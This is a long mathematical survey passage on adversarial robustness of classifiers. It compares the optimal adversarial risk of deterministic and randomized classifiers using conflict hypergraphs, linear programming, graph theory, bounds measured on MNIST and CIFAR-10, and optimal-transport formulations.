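Dai and colleagues give max(p₁, p₂, p₃, ½) as the optimal loss, but this expression is the optimal accuracy. If the masses are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, it equals 0.6, while a classifier that always answers 1 has a loss of only 0.4. The optimal loss is the smaller of 1 − p₁ and ½, which agrees with the general formula they derive just before the example. The mistake is easy to miss when the masses are equal, because the loss and the accuracy are then both ½.

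### A point common to all three balls

If the budget for the same triangle increases to 1.1, the attacker can move all three data points to the center. The probabilities of a correct answer at the three points then add up to at most 1, so no classifier has accuracy above p₁. A constant classifier attains this accuracy, so the gap disappears. Moving all three points to the center is an optimal attack and requires no splitting, so the game now has a pure equilibrium even if the attacker may use only maps.

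The table gives the lowest adversarial risk for the triangle with side 1.9 and equal masses.

| Budget ε | Balls that overlap | Deterministic | Randomized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.95 | None | 0 | 0 |
| From 0.95 to just below 1.097 | Each pair, but not all three | ⅔ | ½ |
| About 1.097 or more | All three | ⅔ | ⅔ |

Randomization helps only in a narrow range of budgets, with the upper end about 15% above the lower. As with two classes, a tiny shift in the data can make the lowest possible risk change abruptly. *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training* gives an example in which three classes share an attack point, and the lowest possible risk drops from ⅔ to ⅓ when one class moves just out of reach of the other two.

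Dai and colleagues also consider a classifier that receives a hint with each input, a pair of labels that includes the true one. The attacker chooses the false label. Even if all three balls share a point, the hint leaves only two possible labels, so the lowest risk with equal masses is again ½.

Randomization doesn't help in any other arrangement of three data points from different classes. If only one pair of balls overlaps, the defender gives up the lighter data point of that pair and protects the other two. García Trillos and colleagues do not list the case where ball 2 overlaps both of the others but balls 1 and 3 are disjoint. The defender can then protect either data point 2 or both of the others, and the better of these options is optimal even among randomized classifiers. With three data points, randomization therefore lowers the risk only if every pair of balls overlaps, no point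 lies in all three balls, and every mass is below ½.

### Single predictions and repeated attempts

The risk of ½ is an average over the classifier's random draws. If the attacker moves each of 1,000 inputs once and the randomized classifier makes a new draw each time, it will make about 500 errors, compared with about 667 for the best deterministic classifier. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues (2023) interpret adversarial risk as a long-term average of this kind. The randomized classifier also spreads its errors evenly, answering wrongly half the time on each class, while "Always 1" is always right on class 1 and always wrong on the other two.

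The randomized classifier loses its advantage if the attacker has two or more attempts at each data point, with a new draw for each, and needs only one success. It is right on all N attempts with probability (½)^N, so its risk is ¾ for two attempts and 99.9% for ten. The risk of "always 1" remains ⅔ for any number of attempts.

No other choice of label probabilities avoids this. If qᵢ is the probability of a correct answer at data point i under the worst attack, the probability of surviving N attempts is

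p₁q₁^N + p₂q₂^N + p₃q₃^N.

This function is convex, so it is largest at a corner of the region of possible values (q₁, q₂, q₃). At a corner, the classifier protects one data point completely, protects none, or is right with probability ½ at all three. For N ≥ 2, being right with probability ½ at all three gives at most ¼, while protecting the heaviest data point gives p₁, which is at least ⅓. A deterministic classifier is therefore optimal for the triangle when the attacker has at least two attempts, whatever the masses.

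The defender could instead toss the coin only once to choose between g₁ and g₂, and keep the result secret. An attacker would then gain nothing by repeating the same input, but would be certain to succeed by trying both overlaps around a data point.

In *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) call the effect of repeated attempts the "Nag Factor", after children who repeat a request until they get their way. It matters most where attempts take little effort and carry little risk, and a single success is valuable. They measured it for randomized smoothing on CIFAR-10. When each query used new noise, accuracy fell as the number of attempts grew, even when each vote used 100 noisy copies of the image, as in the original method. Accuracy stayed constant when every query used the same noise.

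*Dashed Line Defense* (2026) proposes a defence against attackers who use a model's output scores to search for adversarial inputs. The defence is deterministic for a similar reason. An attacker could get around a randomized version by repeating each query until two different outputs appeared, which would take only about five times as many queries.

Fixing the noise can also weaken a defence, because an attacker who knows the noise can tailor the attack to it. Lucas and colleagues tested this with gradient attacks on three defences. Two were about equally robust whether the noise was fixed or new. The third, DiffPure, adds noise to an image and then removes it with a diffusion model, a kind of image generator. Fixing its noise lowered its accuracy under attack from 88% to 67%. Some of this drop may arise because random defences are harder to attack well, which would make the 88% too high.

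Cycling through three fixed noise patterns restored DiffPure's accuracy to 88%, but such a defence is not a deterministic classifier, because it can give the same image different labels on successive queries. Lucas and colleagues conclude that randomness is neither necessary nor sufficient for a robust defence. For the triangle and a single attempt, however, randomness is necessary to reach the lowest adversarial risk of ½, because any fixed rule that the attacker knows has a risk of at least ⅔.

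## Which finite data sets reward randomization

The triangle is one of many arrangements in which a randomized classifier beats every deterministic one. For any finite data set, the optimal deterministic and randomized risks depend only on which ε-balls overlap and on the probabilities of the data points. Dai and colleagues used this fact to compute the lowest possible risk on image data, and in 2025 Gnecco Heredia and colleagues used it to study the randomization gap.

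### Conflicts and packings

Two data points conflict if they have different labels and their ε-balls share a point. The conflict graph has a vertex for each data point and an edge for each conflicting pair. The conflict hypergraph has the same vertices, and its hyperedges are the groups of data points, of any size, whose labels are all different and whose balls all have a common point. In the triangle with side 1.9, the conflict graph is the same at ε = 1 and ε = 1.1, but the three points together form a hyperedge only at ε = 1.1.

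Let p_i be the probability of data point i, and let q_i be the probability that the classifier labels it correctly under the worst attack. The attacker can move all the members of a hyperedge to one place, where their labels have to share a total probability of 1. Every classifier therefore satisfies

Σ q_i ≤ 1, summed over the data points i in e, for every hyperedge e.

Conversely, if values q_i between 0 and 1 satisfy these constraints, some classifier achieves them. As in the earlier construction from the dual problem, the classifier assigns label k at each point z a probability equal to the largest q_i among the class k data points within ε of z. The remaining probability can go to any label.

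The best accuracy of a randomized classifier under attack, 1 − R*_rand, is therefore the maximum of Σ p_i q_i under these constraints. This linear program is known as fractional set packing. For a deterministic classifier, every q_i is 0 or 1, and the construction turns any such values that satisfy the constraints into a deterministic classifier. So 1 − R*_det is the maximum of the same sum with each q_i restricted to 0 or 1. In this case, the defender chooses which data points to protect, no two of them in conflict, to maximize their total probability. The randomization gap is the difference between the two maxima.

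Only pairs matter for deterministic classifiers, because any hyperedge with two protected points contains a conflicting pair. Larger hyperedges can therefore raise the adversarial risk only of randomized classifiers, which is why the gap in the triangle disappears when ε increases from 1 to 1.1.

In the dual linear program, the attacker commits first. For each hyperedge e, the attacker takes an amount w_e of probability from every member and moves it to a common point, until all the probability is used up. A single data point also counts as a hyperedge, so the attacker can leave data in place. The classes that meet at a point are equally likely there, so the defender classifies at most w_e correctly. By linear programming duality, the smallest total Σ w_e equals the best randomized accuracy.

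### Two classes, or inputs on a line

With two classes, every conflict joins a class 1 point to a class 2 point, so the conflict graph is bipartite and no hyperedge has more than two members. The two maxima are then equal by the threshold theorem, so the gap is zero.

Randomization doesn't help on a line either, however many classes there are. For finite data, it is enough to consider a randomized classifier h whose label probabilities change at finitely many points. We can divide a total probability of 1 into K stacks, where stack k has height h_k(z). As z moves to the right, any probability that passes from label j to label k moves from the top of stack j to the top of stack k. Each bit of probability then defines a deterministic classifier, which assigns to z the label of the stack that contains that bit at z.

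Suppose h labels a class k data point correctly with probability q under the worst attack. Stack k is then at least q high throughout that data point's interval, so the part below height q stays in place. At least a share q of the deterministic classifiers therefore assign label k throughout the interval. On average, the deterministic classifiers do at least as well as h at every data point, so at least one of them has an adversarial risk no higher than h's.

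### Missing cliques, odd holes and odd antiholes

In two or more dimensions, Gnecco Heredia and colleagues identify three structures that can produce a gap. A clique is a set of data points in which every two are in conflict. A deterministic classifier can protect at most one member of a clique, whether or not the clique is a hyperedge. Suppose we required Σ q_i ≤ 1 for every clique. Since every hyperedge is a clique, the best accuracy under this stricter requirement, C, is at most the randomized optimum. It is also at least the deterministic optimum. The gap is therefore the sum of two terms, neither of them negative:

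R*_det − R*_rand = [(1 − R*_rand) − C] + [C − (1 − R*_det)].

The first term is positive only if some clique is missing from the hypergraph, as in the triangle at ε = 1. Suppose a missing clique has m equally likely members that make up all the data, and every smaller group of them is a hyperedge. Then the best randomized accuracy is 1/(m − 1) and the best deterministic accuracy is 1/m. The gap is 1/6 for three points and 1/12 for four.

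The second term depends only on the conflict graph and the probabilities. It is zero for every choice of probabilities exactly when the graph is perfect. Chudnovsky, Robertson, Seymour and Thomas proved that a graph is perfect if it contains no odd holes or odd antiholes. A hole is a ring of at least four data points, each of which conflicts with its two neighbours and no others in the ring. In an antihole, each point conflicts with all the others in the ring except its two neighbours. A hole or antihole is odd if it has an odd number of points.

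For a given set of labelled points, some choice of probabilities therefore gives a positive gap if and only if there is a missing clique, an odd hole or an odd antihole. For particular probabilities, one of these structures is necessary for a positive gap but not sufficient. For example, the triangle at ε = 1 always has a missing clique, but its gap is zero if one point has probability ½ or more.

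### Five points in a ring

The smallest odd hole has five points. Suppose five equally likely data points lie at the corners of a regular pentagon with side 1.9, and ε = 1. Neighbouring corners are in conflict, but non-neighbouring corners are about 3.07 apart, too far for their balls to meet.

A deterministic classifier can protect at most two of the five corners, since any three include a pair of neighbours. Its adversarial risk is therefore at least 3/5, and it achieves 3/5 by protecting two corners that are not neighbours.

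A randomized classifier can set every q_i to ½, which gives a risk of ½. No randomized classifier can do better, because adding up the constraints for the five conflicts counts every corner twice, so 2(q₁ + … + q₅) ≤ 5 and the average of the q_i is at most ½. The matching attack sends half of each data point's mass to the midpoint of each adjacent side. The gap is 3/5 − 1/2 = 1/10.

The pentagon needs only three classes, because points that are not in conflict can share a label. The labels around the ring could be 1, 2, 1, 2, 3. In a longer odd ring of n equally likely points, a deterministic classifier can protect (n − 1)/2 of them, so the gap shrinks to 1/(2n). An even ring has no gap, because a deterministic classifier can protect every second point.

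### Budgets that limit each pixel separately

Many experiments on images limit the largest change in any pixel value (the ℓ∞ norm). The ε-balls are then cubes with parallel sides, and if every two cubes in a set overlap, all of them share a point. No clique can therefore be missing from the hypergraph.

Odd holes are still possible under this norm. With ε = 1, the points (0, 0), (2, 0), (3, 2), (1, 3) and (−1, 2) form a ring of five, because neighbours differ by at most 2 in each coordinate and all other pairs differ by at least 3 in some coordinate. If the points are equally likely, the lowest risk is 3/5 for deterministic classifiers and ½ for randomized ones, as in the pentagon, so randomization can help even for images with two pixels.

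Odd antiholes are possible too, and Gnecco Heredia and colleagues give coordinates for one with seven points in seven dimensions. A deterministic classifier can protect only two neighbours, so its best accuracy is 2/7 when the points are equally likely. Any three points form a hyperedge if no two of them are neighbours, which limits the best randomized accuracy to ⅓. The gap is 1/21, or just under five percentage points.

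### How large the gap can be

We can bound the gap from above by keeping only the constraints q_i + q_j ≤ 1 for conflicting pairs. Dropping the others can only raise the best randomized accuracy, and it leaves the deterministic optimum unchanged.

This edge-only program always has an optimal solution in which every q_i is 0, ½ or 1. We can take any optimal solution, add a small number t to every value strictly between 0 and ½, and subtract t from every value strictly between ½ and 1. If a conflicting pair has one value of each kind, its sum stays the same. If both values are at most ½, their sum stays at most 1 as long as neither passes ½. The constraints therefore still hold, and they also hold for small negative t. Since the accuracy is linear in t and was already optimal, it doesn't change. So we can increase t until some value reaches ½, then repeat the step until every value is 0, ½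 or 1.

Let a be the total probability of the data points with value 1 in this solution, and b the total for those with value ½. The edge-only accuracy is a + b/2. A deterministic classifier can protect every point with value 1, together with all the points of one class that have value ½. None of these are in conflict, because a conflicting pair cannot have values 1 and 1 or 1 and ½, and points of the same class never conflict. If the defender picks the class with the most probability, the accuracy is at least a + b/K. Therefore

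R*_det − R*_rand ≤ b(½ − 1/K) ≤ ½ − 1/K.

The randomized risk is at least the edge-only risk, which is at least b/2. This gives a second limit:

R*_det − R*_rand ≤ (1 − 2/K) R*_rand.

Both limits on the gap between the best deterministic and randomized risks are zero for two classes. For three classes, the gap is at most ⅙ and at most a third of the randomized risk, and the triangle with equal masses attains both limits. For K classes, the second limit means that the best deterministic classifier has at most 2 − 2/K times the risk of the best randomized one. This improves on the earlier result that always choosing the most probable label at most doubles the risk. It also means that randomization cannot lower the risk by much in absolute terms if the randomized risk is low.

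### Data with gaps near one half

A regular simplex, the higher-dimensional version of an equilateral triangle, attains the first limit for any number of classes. Its K corners are equally likely data points, one from each class, and its side is greater than √3·ε and at most 2ε. Every two balls overlap, but no three share a point, for the same reason as in the triangle.

A deterministic classifier can protect only one corner, so its best accuracy is 1/K. A randomized classifier can set every q_i to ½, which gives an accuracy of ½. It cannot do better, because any two of the q_i add up to at most 1, so the average of all of them is at most ½. The gap between the two best accuracies is therefore exactly ½ − 1/K. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues use the standard basis vectors as corners and prove that the gap is at least this large.

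Increasing the budget gradually removes this advantage. If the balls around any m corners share a point but those around m + 1 corners do not, the best randomized accuracy is 1/m. The table shows this for ten classes and a simplex with side 2.

| Budget ε | Most balls that share a point | Deterministic risk | Randomized risk | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| From 1 to just below 1.155 | 2 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
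| From 1.155 to just below 1.225 | 3 | 0.9 | 0.667 | 0.233 |
| From 1.225 to just below 1.265 | 4 | 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.15 |
| 1.342 or more | 10 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |

The simplex has only one data point per class, and it cannot produce a gap when the budget limits each pixel separately. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues therefore give another construction, which works for the ℓp norms with p > 1, including Euclidean distance and the ℓ∞ norm. It uses triangle-free graphs, in which no three data points all conflict with one another. Every hyperedge then has at most two members, so setting every q_i to ½ is allowed. It remains to find such a graph in which every set of points without conflicts is small.

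Chung, Cleve and Dagum described a suitable graph in 1993. Their construction arranges six copies of a triangle-free graph in a ring. If an edge connects u and v in the original graph, new edges connect u in each copy to v in the next, and v to u in the next. An edge also connects each vertex to its counterpart in the opposite copy. The new graph has six times as many vertices and still has no triangles, but its largest set without conflicts is at most four times as large. Each repetition of the construction therefore multiplies the upper limit on deterministic accuracy by ⅔.

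If the construction starts with the ring of five, t repetitions give a gap of at least ½ − 0.4 × (⅔)^t. One repetition gives 30 data points and a gap of at least 0.233, and four give 6,480 data points and a gap of at least 0.421.

The next step is to turn the graph into data. For the ℓp norm with finite p, each edge gets its own coordinate, which is 1 for the two data points the edge joins and 0 for all others. Each data point also gets a coordinate of its own, chosen so that all the points have the same norm. Two points that share an edge are then slightly closer together than two that do not, and the data can be rescaled so that 2ε lies between the two distances. (The paper gives the wrong value for the shorter distance, but the argument still works.) A similar construction works for the ℓ∞ norm. Finally, points joined by an edge get different labels.

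For n data points, the number of classes needed is at most of order √(n/log n). By the first limit on the gap, a gap of ½ − δ requires at least 1/δ classes, so a gap of 0.49 requires at least 100. Even on the data that favour randomization most, the defender's risk is high, because the gap can be close to ½ only if the randomized risk is also close to ½ and the deterministic risk is close to 1.

### The difficulty of computing the gap

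Once the hypergraph is known, the best randomized classifier is easier to find than the best deterministic one. It is the solution to a linear program, which can be solved in time polynomial in the number of data points and hyperedges. Finding the best deterministic classifier requires finding a set of points without conflicts that has the largest total probability, which is NP-hard for general graphs. With two classes, the graph is bipartite, so this problem can also be solved in polynomial time.

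Gnecco Heredia and colleagues prove that deciding whether the gap is at least a given number α is co-NP-complete. A "no" answer has a short proof, namely a deterministic classifier whose accuracy is within α of the randomized optimum. Finding such a classifier may be hard, because a fast method for deciding the size of the gap would also solve the NP-hard packing problem. (The appendix defines the fractional problem over the convex hull of the whole-number packings, which would make every gap zero. The proof needs the linear program instead.)

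Checking for missing cliques, odd holes and odd antiholes takes polynomial time. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues conjecture that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time test can determine exactly which distributions have a positive gap. Their hardness theorem does not settle the conjecture, because it allows any value of α, and deciding whether the gap is positive could be easier.

### Bounds on MNIST and CIFAR-10

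Even listing the hyperedges is difficult for image data, because ten classes with 6,000 images each yield more than 10³⁷ groups that might be hyperedges. To test one group under Euclidean distance, Dai and colleagues compute the radius of the smallest ball that contains all its images. The group is a hyperedge if this radius is at most ε.

They first solved the problem exactly for three classes, using the digits 1, 4 and 7 for MNIST. The table gives the lowest risk of a randomized classifier. Its last column applies the three-class limit, a third of that risk, to the full training set.

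| Budget ε | Full training set | 1,000 training images per class | Test set | Upper limit on the gap, full training set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0045 | 0.0020 | 0.0025 | 0.0015 |
| 2.5 | 0.0260 | 0.0193 | 0.0149 | 0.0087 |
| 3 | 0.1098 | 0.0877 | 0.0773 | 0.0366 |
| 3.5 | 0.2587 | 0.2283 | 0.2181 | 0.0862 |

At ε = 2, a randomized classifier can therefore beat the best deterministic one by at most 0.15 percentage points on these training images.

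For all ten classes, Dai and colleagues bounded the optimal risks on the full training sets from above and below. Their lower bounds come from linear programs that include only hyperedges with at most two, three or four members. Leaving out the larger hyperedges removes constraints on the defender, so each program gives a risk no higher than the true randomized optimum.

Their upper bound comes from building a deterministic classifier at random. The procedure repeatedly draws a data point, with probabilities based on the edge-only solution, and protects it if none of the points in conflict with it came up earlier. No two protected points are then in conflict. A generalization of the Caro–Wei theorem gives the expected total probability of the protected points, and at least one deterministic classifier does this well. The optimal risks are therefore in the order

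edge-only risk ≤ R*_rand ≤ R*_det ≤ Caro–Wei bound,

and if the two outer values are close, the gap must be small.

At small budgets they nearly coincided on both data sets, so Dai and colleagues expect little difference between the best deterministic and randomized classifiers there. The Caro–Wei bound began to rise sharply at about ε = 3 on MNIST and ε = 4.5 on CIFAR-10. Beyond those budgets the gap could be larger, but the calculation does not show that it is.

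The larger hyperedges had surprisingly little effect on the results. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 3, including about 3 million hyperedges with three members and 10 million with four did not change the lower bound. At ε = 4, the program took about three minutes with edges alone and almost three hours with three-member hyperedges included, and it did not finish within a day with four-member ones. In the three-class problems, three-member hyperedges made a visible difference only when the risk exceeded about 0.4.

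The values of q_i help explain this. At small budgets, the solutions with and without groups of three were almost identical. At larger budgets, the edge-only solution gave many MNIST images a value near ½, but few of those images belonged to a conflicting group of three that was also a hyperedge. A randomization gap also requires values of ½, because the first limit on the gap is proportional to b, the total probability of the points with that value. If b were 10% with ten classes, the gap could be at most four percentage points.

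Trained networks have a much higher adversarial risk than both the deterministic and the randomized optimum. According to Dai and colleagues, the best certifiably robust models had a risk of 0.27 on MNIST at ε = 1.52 and 0.6 on CIFAR-10 at ε = 1, while the optimal risk on the training data was 0 in both cases. When the randomized optimum is 0, the deterministic optimum is 0 too, so using deterministic networks cannot explain this gap.

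### Newer measurements

In *An Optimal Transport Approach for Computing Adversarial Training Lower Bounds*, García Trillos, Jacobs and colleagues (2024) measured the effect of larger groups under Euclidean distance and the ℓ∞ norm, using 100 images from each of the ten classes of MNIST and CIFAR-10. The bounds from groups of at most two and at most three were nearly identical when the risk was below 0.3.

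They also solved the full problem for four classes with 50 images each. Constraints from pairs alone gave the exact optimum in almost all cases up to a risk of about 0.3. At higher risks the two solutions sometimes differed, especially under the ℓ∞ norm. This fits the geometry of that norm, under which any three images that conflict in pairs form a hyperedge, so the edge-only program leaves out more constraints.

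The analysis also shows that the edge-only bound, which leaves out groups larger than pairs, is close to the true optimum if the optimal attack rarely brings three or more classes together. Suppose the attacker brings an amount w from each of three classes to one point. An attacker limited to pairs can instead use three meeting points, one for each pair of classes, with w/2 from each class in the pair. The defender's best accuracy then rises from w to 3w/2.

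García Trillos and García Trillos (2025), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions*, found much the same on 50 images of each of the digits 1, 4, 7 and 9. Limiting the groups to two or three classes had little effect at small budgets.

The theory also extends to cross-entropy, the loss that most networks minimize in training. The constraints on the q_i stay the same, but the defender now minimizes −Σ p_i log q_i. In the earlier two-point example with masses 0.6 and 0.4, the best values are 1 and 0 for the zero-one loss, and 0.6 and 0.4 for cross-entropy. A network trained to resist attacks may therefore output intermediate probabilities even when drawing labels from them would cause more errors.

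The bounds in García Trillos and colleagues and in García Trillos and García Trillos apply directly only to the randomized optimum. They also limit the gap between the deterministic and randomized optima, because with K classes that gap is at most (1 − 2/K) times the randomized optimum. For ten classes and an optimal randomized risk of 0.05, the best deterministic classifier has a risk of at most 0.09.

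All of these measurements use finite samples, and a classifier that is optimal for a sample can fit the sample's individual images. In the three-class MNIST problem at ε = 3, the optimal risk was 0.088 with 1,000 images per class and 0.110 on the full training set, which has about six times as many. Both the optimal risk and the optimal deterministic risk tend to be too low on a sample, so the gap between them could be larger or smaller for the whole distribution. A larger sample does not always solve the problem, because a tiny change in the distribution can make the optimal risk jump, as in the three-class example from *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training*.

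## Existence of optimal classifiers for general multiclass data

For finite data, optimal randomized and deterministic classifiers always exist. The linear program on the conflict hypergraph has an optimal solution, which gives a randomized classifier. A deterministic classifier can protect only finitely many different sets of data points, so one of them must be best. These arguments don't work for infinitely many data points, but a 2023 theorem of García Trillos and colleagues shows that an optimal randomized classifier still exists. An optimal deterministic classifier also exists if the attacker is limited to open balls, but it may not exist with closed balls and three classes.

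### A saddle point for any number of classes

Let μ be the distribution of the labelled data. As in the distributional model, the attacker replaces μ by another distribution ν at a transport cost C(μ, ν). García Trillos and colleagues prove that there are a Borel randomized classifier f* and a distribution ν* such that

R(f*, ν) − C(μ, ν) ≤ R(f*, ν*) − C(μ, ν*) ≤ R(f, ν*) − C(μ, ν*)

for every ν and every Borel randomized classifier f. The attacker cannot gain by changing ν*, and the defender cannot gain by changing f*. With a fixed budget, the pair is an exact equilibrium between a randomized classifier and an attack plan.

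The theorem requires a compactness condition. Whenever points x_n stay in a bounded region and the costs of moving them to points z_n stay bounded, some subsequence of the pairs (x_n, z_n) must converge. Since staying in place has zero cost, this condition implies the earlier requirement that bounded sets have compact closure, which infinite-dimensional normed spaces do not meet. For a fixed budget ε, that earlier requirement is enough, because moves of length at most ε keep the points z_n in a bounded region.

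### The attacker's problem as a barycenter

Let P_i(E) again be the probability that a data point belongs to class i and has its input in E. Suppose the attacker moves the data, turning P₁, …, P_K into ν₁, …, ν_K. The defender does best by choosing the class with the most mass at each point. For finite data, the accuracy is then the sum of these largest masses over all points. In general, it is the smallest total mass of a measure λ satisfying λ(E) ≥ ν_i(E) for every region E and every class i.

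The attacker wants the covering measure to be as small as possible, so for a fixed budget

1 − R*_rand = min { total mass of λ : λ ≥ ν_i for every i, and each ν_i is within the budget of P_i }.

For other costs, the attacker minimizes the mass of λ plus the transport costs. García Trillos and colleagues call this a generalized barycenter problem. The ordinary barycenter problem is to find a distribution that minimizes the cost of transporting several others, all of the same mass, onto it. In the generalized problem, the classes may have different masses, and λ only has to be at least as large as each displaced class everywhere.

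The minimum exists because the covering measures can be limited to total mass 1 and the budget keeps that mass from escaping to infinity. A sequence of ever better attacks therefore has a convergent subsequence, whose limit still satisfies the budget and the covering condition.

### Grouping data from different classes

At each point, λ can be divided into layers. Suppose the displaced masses of three classes at z are 0.1, 0.25 and 0.4. The first layer holds 0.1 from each class, the second holds 0.15 from each of classes 2 and 3, and the last holds 0.15 from class 3 alone. Counted once per layer, these amounts add up to 0.1 + 0.15 + 0.15 = 0.4, the mass of λ at z.

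The attacker can therefore start by choosing which data to bring together. For every non-empty set A of classes, let π_A be a measure on groups that contain one data point x_i from each class i in A. A group costs 1 + c_A, where c_A is the lowest total cost of moving its members to a common point. The attacker minimizes

Σ_A ∫ (1 + c_A) dπ_A,

subject to the condition that the groups use up all the data of each class. This is the multimarginal transport form of the problem. An ordinary transport problem pairs points from two distributions, while a multimarginal one forms groups from several.

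For a fixed budget, c_A is 0 if the ε-balls around the group's members share a point and infinite otherwise. The attacker then minimizes the total mass of the groups. For finite data, this minimization is the attacker's linear program on the hypergraph of Dai and colleagues.

The triangle with side 1.9 provides a check when each class has mass ⅓ spread uniformly over a disc of radius 0.02 around its corner. At ε = 1, the attacker can bring together any two points from different classes, because they are at most 1.94 apart. No three points from different classes fit in a ball of radius 1, because the smallest ball around the three corners has radius 1.097, and shifting each corner by 0.02 cannot reduce this below 1.077. The attacker can form pairs of total mass ⅙ for every two classes. Each class then contributes ⅙ + ⅙ = ⅓, as required, and the groups have total mass ½.

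Each group contains at most two data points, so no grouping has a smaller total, and the lowest randomized risk is ½. A deterministic classifier can protect data from only one class, so its lowest risk is ⅔. The randomization gap of ⅙ persists when all three classes have densities. At ε = 1.12, any three points from different classes fit in one ball, so the groups have total mass ⅓ and both risks are ⅔.

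Larger groups aren't always better for the attacker. Let ε = 1, and put three data points with labels 1, 2 and 3 at distance 1 from the origin, in directions 120° apart. Add a second point at distance 2.9 in each direction, with labels 2, 3 and 1 respectively. All six points are equally likely. The attacker could move the three inner points to the origin, but each outer point would then form its own group, giving four groups of total mass ⅔. Pairing each inner point with the outer point in the same direction gives three groups of total mass ½. This is optimal because the defender can always classify the three outer points correctly.

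With n_i data points in class i, the attacker needs at most (n₁ + 1) × … × (n_K + 1) − 1 destinations, one for each possible group. For four classes of 50 images each, the maximum is 6,765,200. García Trillos and colleagues also rewrite the problem with a single measure on groups of K places, using a "ghost" element to fill the empty places in smaller groups. Standard multimarginal algorithms can then solve it, although the researchers warn that these may require too much computation beyond four classes.

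### From continuous costs to a fixed budget

The values g_i(x) from the earlier measurability argument solve the dual of the grouping problem. The dual maximizes their average over the data, subject to the values in each group summing to at most 1 + c_A. For a bounded cost that changes gradually with distance, García Trillos and colleagues obtain continuous solutions with values between 0 and 1. A minimax theorem shows that the dual maximum equals the attacker's minimum.

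For a fixed budget, the proof uses the continuous costs c_n described earlier. The corresponding solutions gⁿ have a subsequence whose averages over every region converge to those of a limit g. Since c_n never exceeds the true cost, g satisfies the constraints of the original problem.

Proving that g is optimal requires showing that the attacker's minimum for c_n converges to the minimum for the fixed budget. This convergence can fail without compactness. Suppose a space contains two data points of different classes, 2 apart, and other points z₁, z₂, … that are 1 apart from one another, with z_m at distance 1 + 1/m from both data points. At ε = 1 the attacker cannot move the data points to a common point. Under every continuous cost c_n, however, the cost of moving both to z_m tends to 0 as m grows. If the data points are equally likely, the approximate problems therefore all have optimal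 risk ½, while the true optimal risk is 0. In a compact space, a subsequence of the z_m would converge to a point at distance 1 from both data points, so the attacker could bring them together at ε = 1 as well.

The last step turns g into a classifier. The limiting construction described earlier, with averages taken first, gives Borel label probabilities f_i with

f_i(z) + c(x, z) ≥ g_i(x)

for almost every class i data point x and every destination z. With a fixed budget, the classifier is therefore right at x with probability at least g_i(x), wherever the attacker moves the point. Its accuracy under attack is at least the average of g, which equals 1 − R*_rand, so it is optimal. Any optimal attack from the barycenter problem completes the saddle point.

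### Whether the deterministic optimum is attained

With three or more classes, there may be no deterministic classifier with the same risk as f*, and always predicting the label that f* makes most probable can double the risk. In the triangle at ε = 1, the risk rises from ½ to 1 if the optimal classifier's ties are broken cyclically, as in g₁.

No published theorem appears to settle whether a deterministic classifier always attains the best deterministic risk for general data with more than two classes. García Trillos and colleagues prove this only for two classes. Bungert and colleagues' proof for open balls corrects a classifier on a negligible set of points. García Trillos and colleagues point out an obstacle to extending it to more classes, which is that correcting each label's probability separately could make the probabilities at a point add up to more than 1.

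For open balls in Euclidean space, we can avoid this obstacle by working with the protected data points instead of the decision regions. Let S_i be the set of points whose entire open ε-ball has label i. Each S_i is closed, and points in different sets are at least 2ε apart. Conversely, given any closed sets S_i with this spacing, a deterministic classifier can protect them by giving label i to every point less than ε from S_i. The defender therefore has to maximize P₁(S₁) + … + P_K(S_K) over closed sets at least 2ε apart.

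Some sequence of such collections has accuracies that approach the supremum. The compactness theorem for sets that Awasthi and colleagues use in their two-class proof gives a subsequence that converges in the coarse sense to closed sets S₁, …, S_K. Points in different limit sets are limits of points at least 2ε apart, so they are also at least 2ε apart. Any point that belongs to infinitely many of the sets for class i also belongs to S_i, so by Fatou's lemma the accuracy of the limit sets is at least the supremum. The limit sets therefore give an optimal deterministic classifier for any distribution and any number of classes.

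Applying the same argument to the region under the graph of each function q_i gives an optimal randomized classifier for open balls at every budget. The theorem of García Trillos and colleagues covers all but at most countably many budgets in that model.

If all classes have densities, a deterministic classifier has the same adversarial risk with open and closed balls, so an optimal deterministic classifier exists for closed balls too. Without densities, this argument can fail, because two data points with disjoint closed ε-balls are more than 2ε apart, but a sequence of such pairs can converge to a pair exactly 2ε apart.

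A three-class example shows that the optimum may then not be attained. Let u(θ) = (cos θ, sin θ), and let α be an angle that is an irrational fraction of a full turn. Each class has mass ⅓ and lies on a closed curve in six-dimensional space, with θ distributed uniformly:

- class 1 at (u(θ), 0, u(θ)),
- class 2 at (u(θ), u(θ), 0),
- class 3 at (0, u(θ), u(θ + α)),

where 0 stands for the origin of the plane. The squared distance between a class 1 point with angle θ and a class 2 point with angle φ is 2 + |u(θ) − u(φ)|². It is smallest when the angles are equal. At ε = 1/√2, the two points therefore conflict only if θ = φ. For the same reason, a class 2 point conflicts only with the class 3 point at the same angle, and a class 3 point at θ conflicts only with the class 1 point at θ + α.

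The conflicts form endless chains: class 1 at θ, class 2 at θ, class 3 at θ, class 1 at θ + α, and so on. A deterministic classifier can protect at most one of any two neighbours, so its accuracy is at most ½, but it can get as close to ½ as desired. To do this, the defender chooses a short arc of angles, cuts each chain before every class 1 point in that arc, and protects every second point in each piece, always leaving out the last one. A shorter arc makes the pieces longer, so less accuracy is lost at the cuts.

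An accuracy of exactly ½ is impossible. It would require protected and unprotected points to alternate along almost every chain. The class 1 points at θ and θ + 2α are six steps apart, so they would have the same status. A measurable set of angles that is unchanged by an irrational rotation has either zero or full measure, so the classifier would have to protect almost all of class 1 or almost none of it. But the class 1 points at θ and θ + α are three steps apart, so they would have opposite statuses, which is a contradiction.

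A randomized classifier attains a risk of ½ by choosing between the two labels with equal probability wherever two balls touch. The randomization gap in this example is zero, but no deterministic classifier is optimal. With open balls, no conflicts occur at this budget, and a deterministic classifier has risk 0.

### Other losses

In 2025, García Trillos and García Trillos extended the dual and barycenter formulas to other convex losses. Suppose the loss is β(v) when the classifier gives the correct label probability v, where β is convex and never increases with v. The covering condition λ ≥ ν_i then becomes a penalty φ(s) on the density s of ν_i relative to λ, where

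φ(s) = −inf over t > 0 of [ β(t)s + t ].

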